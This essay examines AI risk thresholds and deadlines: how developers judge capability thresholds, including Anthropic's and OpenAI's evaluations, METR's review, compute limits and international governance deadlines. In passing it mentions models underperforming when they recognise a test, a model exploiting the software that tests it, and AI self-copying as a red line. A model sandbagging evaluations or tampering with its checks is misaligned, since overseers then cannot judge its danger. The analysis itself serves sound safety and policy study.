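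A second objection is that people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each institution people might use to protect themselves is under pressure from the others. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it must. Governments already tax companies and redistribute income, and people will have more power to extend these policies while employers still need their labor. The argument is weakest for the early steps, when people have lost little influence and voters can still reverse the loss.

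*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But if AI damaged the economy, companies might no longer be able to pay for the chips and electricity that further progress requires, and the loss of power could limit itself.

This would be a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which economic structures erode, than for gradual disempowerment, in which the economy can appear to thrive. Even in Kasirzadeh's scenario, systems already in use could keep causing damage after progress stopped. Companies can also pause progress deliberately, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but that pause followed a visible incident, which a slow fall in labour's share of income would not produce.

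The case for the gradual scenarios therefore rests mainly on plausible mechanisms. These are good reasons to watch for accumulated harm, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how likely it is or when it would become irreversible.

### What a threshold would measure

A regulator could limit the total risk from a series of releases by setting a budget of, say, 5% over ten years and subtracting the estimated risk of each release. But such estimates are unreliable, and an error that hardly matters for one model can greatly change the total for many. If the risk per model is 0.2% instead of an estimated 0.1%, the total for 200 models is 33% instead of 18%.

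Kasirzadeh lists four things that should inform a critical threshold for wider social harm: the likelihood and impact of the risks, how earlier risks developed, the views of a diverse group of experts, and regular monitoring. She leaves the actual value to other work. She also recommends updating the threshold as society changes, which keeps it relevant but could bring back the shifting baseline. If experts reset the acceptable level of surveillance every year to match what people have grown used to, society may never reach the threshold.

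Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Their argument suggests some quantities that a government could track:

| Indicator | Possible sign of trouble | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP, now about 60% in the US | A lasting fall | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Consumer spending, now about 70% of US GDP | A lasting fall | Government payments can hold it up after people have lost their bargaining power |
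| Taxes on AI profits as a share of state revenue | The state depends on them more than on taxes from people's work | It also depends on how a country chooses to tax companies |
| Share of business decisions made by AI | People stop making major investment and hiring decisions | A manager may formally approve decisions without examining them |

None of these would be enough alone. Labour's share could also stay high for years while AI took over the decisions that matter most.

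White's comparison of widely spaced settings helps with slow indicators like these. A one-point fall in labour's share could be ordinary variation, and officials the following year would compare the new figure with one that had already fallen. If the share fell by a point every year, a comparison with a fixed year would show a ten-point loss after a decade. A government could decide now that a share below 50% will trigger a review, however small the latest yearly change. A developer's safety framework could not serve this purpose, because no single company controls how much of the economy goes to wages.

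## How a capability threshold can be crossed without a known moment

Even for its own models, a developer often can't say when one of them crossed a capability threshold, because there are five steps between the wording of a threshold and a verdict on a model:

1. The company describes the dangerous ability in words.
2. Testers choose tasks that stand in for it, since they can't let anyone build a real weapon to see whether the model helps.
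3. They try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, which researchers call elicitation.
4. They work out what the scores imply about the danger.
5. Somebody with authority decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A different choice at any step can change the verdict, or its date, even if the model stays the same.

### Vague wording

Companies describe similar dangers in very different terms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare the thresholds that companies have published for cyberattacks. Four of them are below. (A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)

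| Company | The threshold, in short | What testers would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them | How much help is material |
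| Magic, a smaller developer | Among other signs, makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find zero-days | What the work costs without the model |

Magic's number is less precise than it looks, because testers would have to estimate an attacker's costs with and without the model. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence about real attacks.

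The baseline also matters. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic has used those available in 2023. The same model can therefore seem more dangerous by OpenAI's measure than by Anthropic's.

Sometimes a model meets a threshold as written, but the company decides that the wording is wrong. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns significant help with new chemical or biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes what the company wrote about Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic said that the wording, taken at face value, applied to that model and to "many models already". But it considered this reading too literal to match the risk it had in mind, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well be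 right about the risk, but an outsider who had only the published wording would have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, distinguishes two kinds of test. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails it is probably safe. A rule-in test is much harder, and a pass is positive evidence of danger. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. When a model passes one, the company concludes only that the test can no longer show the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous.

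A test is saturated when models score so well that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with 30 attempts at each. The model had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests, and the company said it could no longer use them to track progress.

Scores near a pass mark can also be misleading. In one test of tasks involved in obtaining a dangerous virus, Anthropic treats a score below 0.5 as ruling out its lower threshold for biological weapons, and a score above 0.8 as evidence that the model has crossed it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, lower than the older Claude Opus 4.5 (about 0.85) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 0.89), although Anthropic considered it its strongest biology model. Someone who relied on this test alone would conclude that Opus 4.6 was less dangerous than the older models.

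Elicitation can change a score even more. A language model usually works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it plan, act and check its results. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of AI software run faster. The pass mark was a 100-fold speed-up, and a 300-fold speed-up represented about 40 hours of expert work. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, notes that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. According to Anthropic, this was more than twice what the model achieved with the standard scaffold, so the standard result must have been below 214-fold. The model passed with both scaffolds, but it exceeded the 40-hour mark only with the experimental one.

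A model could cross a capability threshold while customers are already using it, without further training, if somebody builds a better scaffold for running it.

Models may also perform worse if they recognise they are being tested. Anthropic tries to avoid underestimating them by testing several versions from different points in training, including some without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In its automated tests for biological and similar weapons, it reports the highest score any version achieved. This makes Anthropic less likely to miss a danger, but it can't reveal an ability that no tester managed to draw out.

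### What a passed test proves

Suppose that 90% of models above a threshold pass a certain test, and 60% of models below it pass too. Before testing a new model, its developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it is above the threshold. Of 100 such models, 30 would be above it and 27 of those would pass. Another 70 would be below it, and 42 of those would pass. If the new model passes, the chance that it is above the threshold is

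27 ÷ (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

The developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous has risen from 30% to 39%, which is too low to conclude that it is and far too high to call it safe. The test was worth running mainly because the model might have failed it, which would have lowered the estimate to 3 ÷ (3 + 28), or about 10%.

The same calculation shows what happens to a test as models improve, and why a rule-in test is more informative when a model passes:

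| Test | Pass rate above the threshold | Pass rate below it | Chance of being above after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| The same test, saturated | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |
| A rule-in test | 60% | 2% | 93% | 15% |

A pass on the saturated test barely changes the developer's estimate, and about 96% of models pass it.

More tests of the same quality would help only if they were independent. Three passes on independent tests like the first would raise the estimate from 30% to 59%. But if all three tests cover textbook knowledge, a model that passes one will probably pass the others, so the second and third passes would add little.

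Jackson and colleagues propose extending this kind of reasoning to a chain of events with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that researchers update as evidence arrives. The network would make a company's assumptions visible, so others could dispute a particular number instead of the whole verdict. It would still need pass rates like the 90% and 60% above, and nobody can measure the 90% figure directly until some models are known to be above the threshold.

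### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's older policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed this threshold, but it could not rule that out.

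Precautionary activation solves part of the problem. A company that can't tell when a model becomes dangerous may still know when it can no longer show that the model is safe, and it can put safeguards in place then. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had done this at reasonable cost. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

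When a developer activates safeguards as a precaution depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A developer with poor tests can't rule out danger for as long as one with excellent tests, so it should activate its safeguards sooner, although it may be tempted to treat its lack of evidence as reassuring.

Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause and admitting that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

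Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. For example, a six-month study of Opus 4.5 that started in November 2025 would have ended in May 2026, after Anthropic had introduced Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. A finding that Opus 4.5 was safe would not have applied to the newer models, though a finding that it was dangerous probably would have.

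Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Precautionary activation works badly for this purpose. A company that can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold may have reason enough to protect that model, but Anthropic found that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking the whole industry to do the same.

### A survey of sixteen employees

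In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 against its AI research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic's benchmarks could no longer rule this out. The company relied instead on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that the model could fully replace such a researcher with the tools available then or in the near future.

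METR examined this reasoning between March and April 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Its objections to the survey were quite specific:

- The lowest answer available on the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen it. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.
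- Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly.
- The survey's title referred to the next safety level, and a heading described abilities "that we don't expect to see". Either could have nudged employees towards lower estimates.
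- METR's own trials had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers suggested a higher risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk.

METR also thought the threshold might be in the wrong place. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, research could speed up enormously. But no model would have fully replaced a researcher, so the threshold would not have been crossed.

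METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed mainly because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. The verdict turned out to be right, but people could be confident in it only after the release, and they might also have learned only then if the model had been dangerous.

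METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the review criticises the company's main evidence, so the company doesn't appear to have controlled it.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that releasing the model was probably fine but that the procedure behind the decision had broken down. He objected that outside testers had only days to examine the model, and he doubted that the same procedure would reveal a good reason to stop a more dangerous model. He also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but worried about groupthink and social pressure among Anthropic's employees. The company's staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could exploit this, though it found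 no evidence of such intentions.

Anthropic's best defence is that the verdict mattered less than it seems. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The company had already promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on such subjective judgements. It was therefore applying the safeguards whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This works as long as the safeguards are affordable, but a company has much more reason to insist on proof that a model has crossed the threshold when they are expensive.

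### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as meeting its "High" threshold for biology when it released the model in August 2025, though it said it did not have "definitive evidence" of this. It treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in April 2026 as well.

The "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

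On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it designated Astra its first "Critical" model for cyberattacks. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days after the designation, it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

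Several things could explain the change between 7 August and 1 September. Further training or a better scaffold could have made Astra more capable. OpenAI could have obtained stronger evidence about an ability that the model already had in early August. Or the evidence could have stayed much the same while OpenAI changed its mind about how much doubt was acceptable so close to a release. The two dates don't show which of these happened, or when Astra became able to carry out such attacks.

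The earlier announcement may have mattered more for safety. OpenAI began restricting internal work when it could no longer rule out the danger, more than three weeks before it confirmed the threshold. Waiting for the designation would have left the model under weaker controls during that time. With the designation, OpenAI told customers, governments and competitors that it now considered the ability real, not just something it could not rule out.

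### A common threshold for cyberattacks

If companies used the same threshold and the same test, outsiders could at least check whether a model had crossed it. Anterola and colleagues tried to design such thresholds in July 2026. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

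Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $60 million, an increase of $40 million. The researchers then adjust for who can use the model. Access through a public service counts as 1, restricted access as less, and publishing the model for download can count as more.

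To estimate the chance of success, they use a simulated attack on a company's computer network that takes 32 steps. These results are for attempts in which each model could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
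| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High", introduced safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but it triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of the policy had left the matter undecided, and the third version dropped it. Anthropic may still have taken precautions with Mythos Preview, but its policy did not require any for the model's cyberattack capability.

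Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes the whole attack at least some of the time. Under that rule, both companies would have had to act. The rule is clear and outsiders can check it, which makes it an improvement over words like "severe". But it still doesn't identify the moment a model crosses the threshold.

With only ten attempts, luck matters a lot. The paper lists Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but a model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Mythos Preview had completed the attack in only three of ten attempts in an earlier evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

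The researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky attempt. But with the method they chose, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.25%. A stricter rule could require the lower end to be above, say, 5%, but someone would then have to justify that number, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

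Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens may succeed with more. The researchers would therefore fix the budget in advance, which makes the test fair but doesn't stop an attacker from using more tokens.

The researchers' estimate of the harm is much less certain than the test results. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require restrictions that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restriction helps, and they left out what defenders gain from AI. They assumed that worldwide harm without AI is $500 billion a year, but it could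 plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $100 billion, the added harm would still be about $14 billion. The claim that unrestricted access adds more than $1 billion therefore holds even if the $500 billion figure is far too high, but the $68 billion estimate is too uncertain to guide a decision by itself.

One proposed threshold for automated AI research is based on speed. A model crosses it if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. At five times the trend rate, the field would make 15 months of progress in those three months, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year also amounts to 12 extra months. But nobody can confirm that a model has crossed the three-month threshold until the three months are over, and by then the field has already made a year of extra progress.

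### Why biology gets no number

The same method did not produce a usable threshold for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, researchers can count attempts, successes and losses, and use the results to correct their estimates. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers have to ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker is to succeed, and can't check the answers against real attacks.

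There is also no biological equivalent of the 32-step network attack. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models had not saturated, that several organisations had validated, and that covered the whole path from planning to release, but found none. The closest was a series of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 helped slightly less. The samples were small and no margins of error were published, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall.

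An attacker has to get through several stages, and AI helps much more with some than with others. Suppose planning has a 30% chance of success and all the practical stages together have a 1% chance, so the overall chance is 0.3%. If a model raises the chance for planning to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9%. Success is three times as likely, but still very unlikely. This would count as a large increase in danger under a threshold based on the ratio, but might not count under one based on the absolute chance.

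Practical barriers can also be weaker than they look if there are several ways around them. If an attacker can try two independent routes to a material, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10%. Automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may lower these barriers further. The researchers therefore say a threshold should eventually measure how much AI helps with the practical stages, and they leave the number out until better evidence exists. That seems more useful than a precise figure nobody could test, but companies must rely on precaution in the meantime.

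### Compute thresholds

A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training does have a known moment of crossing. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations), and its developer then has stricter duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

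A developer can calculate in advance when a training run will cross a compute threshold, without interpreting a virology exam or surveying its staff. If its computers perform 10^20 operations a second, they reach 10^25 operations after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and 10^26 after about 11 and a half days.

Nothing in particular happens to the model's abilities after 28 hours. The compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^25 operations this year will need only 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after, well below the European threshold. Training compute also doesn't measure what happens when people use the model. In the simulated network attack, a larger token budget made the same model more capable without more training.

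In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, because training compute is such an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and set those by asking how much risk is acceptable. Under this approach, a regulator could use training compute to set the date by which a developer must start testing a model. The regulator would still need a way to require tests of models below the compute threshold, since smaller models can also be dangerous.

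## Deadlines that pass unmet and deadlines that hurry the decision

Everyone can tell when a date has arrived, so a deadline avoids most of the measurement problems that capability thresholds have. But a deadline can pass without changing anything if nobody has to act on it, and if somebody does, they may rush the work that was supposed to inform their decision.

### The 2026 date for autonomous weapons

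Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without human intervention. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief from July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban those that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that he repeated the 2026 deadline that October in a joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

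Guterres could recommend a date but not impose one, because only states can make a treaty. They were discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block an agreement.

The members responded within weeks, in November 2023, by asking a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument and report in 2026. The group would meet for ten days a year, or about 30 days in all. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, objected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this would use up all the time until the deadline without treaty negotiations.

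The experts did meet their own deadline. They had to report to a review conference at the end of 2026, and preferably finish before the end of 2025, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. They missed the preferred date but adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Unlike Guterres's date, this deadline applied to a particular group with a limited task and a conference due to receive its report. In den Bosch had already said in March that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's deadline, which he described as outside the talks' remit (Al-Monitor, 2026).

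A month before the review conference opened on 16 November, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). At the conference, about 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended with an agreement to talk for two more years. Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

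Some later accounts understate the missed goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but he originally recommended concluding a treaty by then. In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also recalled that Guterres had wanted a treaty "negotiated and even concluded" by the end of the year. States did not meet the weaker goal either, because they never agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

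Nakamitsu and the conference's Swiss chair nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement". After more than ten years of discussion, members had agreed to develop an instrument, and a binding one was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that members had missed an opportunity to start negotiating immediately. Mother Jones (2026) pointed out that the eventual rules could be optional.

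Governments that resist a treaty have their own reasons. In 2021, when the previous review conference also sent the issue back to experts, the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law already requires. Russia is traditionally unwilling to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A practical argument for waiting for these countries is that a treaty without the main producers would leave out many of the weapons it was meant to control.

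Supporters of a treaty can reply that countries without such weapons can still agree never to buy them, and that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines started with a group of willing states. The convention also has a procedure that doesn't require consensus. If a state proposes a new protocol and a majority of members agree, the Secretary-General must convene a conference to negotiate it. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a majority is 65 members, and 66 had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Some of them might not vote to bypass the others, but the figure suggests that enough states were willing and that the consensus rule stopped them.

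Armies have not waited for the talks. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine steer themselves for the last 500 metres of an attack. Activists told the Los Angeles Times that some armed drones can already strike targets independently, though they are not yet in widespread use. The more armies rely on such weapons, the harder they will be to ban, as in Collingridge's account of how technologies become entrenched.

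### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols.

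The institute had no authority over the laboratories. The signatories said governments should impose a moratorium if companies would not pause quickly, but they had no authority over governments either.

If companies had paused at once, the six months would have ended on 22 September 2023. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this was OpenAI's own plan. He thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May, Google said it was training its next large model, Gemini, and in July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

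Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers instead of harm that AI companies were already causing. Others doubted that anyone could verify a pause, or thought it would only help competitors who ignored it.

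The proposal was also vague about when the pause should end. "At least" six months allowed for a longer pause, but the signatories didn't say who would decide whether the protocols were good enough. If companies had stopped and failed to agree on any protocols, they could have resumed training after six months having learned little. The time limit probably made the request seem more reasonable, but it had no clear connection to how long the safety work would take.

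### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A later campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks governments for rules instead of asking companies for a pause. It began in September 2025, and the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage it. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to back the agreement with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it.

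The organisers have no power over governments and set no penalty for missing the date. They warn that waiting longer could leave less room to act. They say they chose 2026 partly because of expert forecasts of when AI systems could copy themselves and spread across the internet without help. The earliest forecast was late 2025 and the median was 2027.

Even an agreement in December 2026 could be late under the timing rule. States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the organisers' examples of successful cooperation, in 1993, but it took effect only in 1997. With the same delay, an AI treaty signed at the end of 2026 would take effect around 2031. National laws could take effect sooner, and companies might change their behaviour once they knew a treaty was coming, but the deadline applies only to reaching the agreement, not to putting its protections in place.

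The call asks for a finished agreement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' more detailed plan had a weaker goal. It suggested that by then the UN General Assembly could consider a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch negotiations on a binding treaty.

In early December 2026 the deadline was still a few weeks away, and governments had neither agreed on red lines nor started negotiating a treaty on them. They had taken smaller steps:

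- In July, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign had hoped that it would produce a document defining the red lines, but the meeting was not intended to forge a treaty, GDN Online reported.
- In September, a group of leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But their statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).
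- On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported an appeal launched by the French president. The companies promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions.

The September statement comes closest to the campaign's plan because a group of willing states issued it. But exploring an institution falls far short of negotiating a treaty, and no government has to do anything further by 31 December.

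One objection to the deadline is that governments would have to agree on prohibitions that nobody has fully written. The campaign deliberately endorses no specific red lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a test needs a clear boundary, and that "power-seeking" is hard to distinguish from the ordinary use of resources to finish a task. It is easier to define when an AI system has copied itself without permission. The article also says that developers should prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, and that for many current language models they probably can't.

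Governments could start with the easier prohibitions. An agreement on self-copying alone would be less than the campaign wants, but easier to finish on time than a complete list. Having a text may not be enough, however. In the weapons talks, members had one in November and still could not agree to negotiate a treaty from it.

### Guterres's new date

On 23 November 2026, two days after the weapons talks ended, Guterres set another deadline. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

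He again had no authority to make them do it, and the published accounts mention no consequence if they don't. His term ends on 31 December, before the year is up. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he planned to recommend the matter to his successor, whom the UN had not yet selected. The successor could adopt, change or ignore the deadline.

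The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are competing for leadership in AI and may not cooperate. In September, President Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", as quoted in Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Governments will have at least one occasion to work on a framework, the second UN Global Dialogue in New York in 2027.

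A "framework" is also easier to deliver than a treaty. Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Governments could agree on a useful testing regime within a year, or they could publish a list of principles and call it a framework, and either way they could claim to have met the deadline. The weapons treaty was a more demanding goal, but it was clear in November 2026 that states had missed it.

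Guterres has shown that he knows rushing can do harm. When a journalist asked in September whether world leaders should hold an AI summit at the following week's General Assembly, he answered that there was no time to prepare one properly.

### A binding date that legislators moved

Unlike these appeals, the EU's deadline for high-risk AI systems had legal force. Companies that break the AI Act's rules for these systems risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier, on 27 July.

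The deadline for uses such as sorting job applications is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's main reason was that the preparations were late. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply, and some countries had not chosen the authorities that would supervise those companies. If the duties had begun anyway, companies might have spent money on measures that did not match the final standards, and small companies would have had the most trouble guessing what to do.

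Digital rights groups objected that people would go without protection during the delay. A job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in early 2027 can't rely on the postponed duties. The delay may also be unfair to companies that prepared on time, because they have paid for compliance that their competitors can put off. And if lawmakers will postpone a law because its standards aren't ready, companies that help write the standards have less reason to hurry.

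The delay may have some lasting effects. Under the AI Act, many high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A company that launches a system in November 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would apply if it launched the same system a month later. The exemption saves companies from redesigning every old product at once, but it gives them a reason to rush new ones out before the deadline.

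The Commission had originally proposed that duties for uses such as hiring begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. This would have tied the start to the reason for the delay, but companies would not have known the date in advance. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will again arrive whether or not the standards are ready.

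| Deadline | Who set it | Power over those who had to act | Consequence of missing it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons treaty by 2026 | Guterres | None | None | States extended talks to 2028 |
| Six-month AI pause from March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | None | Signatories wanted governments to step in | No leading laboratory announced the pause, and no government imposed one |
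| Red lines by the end of 2026 | Campaign groups | None | None | Not yet due, and no agreement |
| AI risk framework by November 2027 | Guterres | None | None announced | Not yet due |
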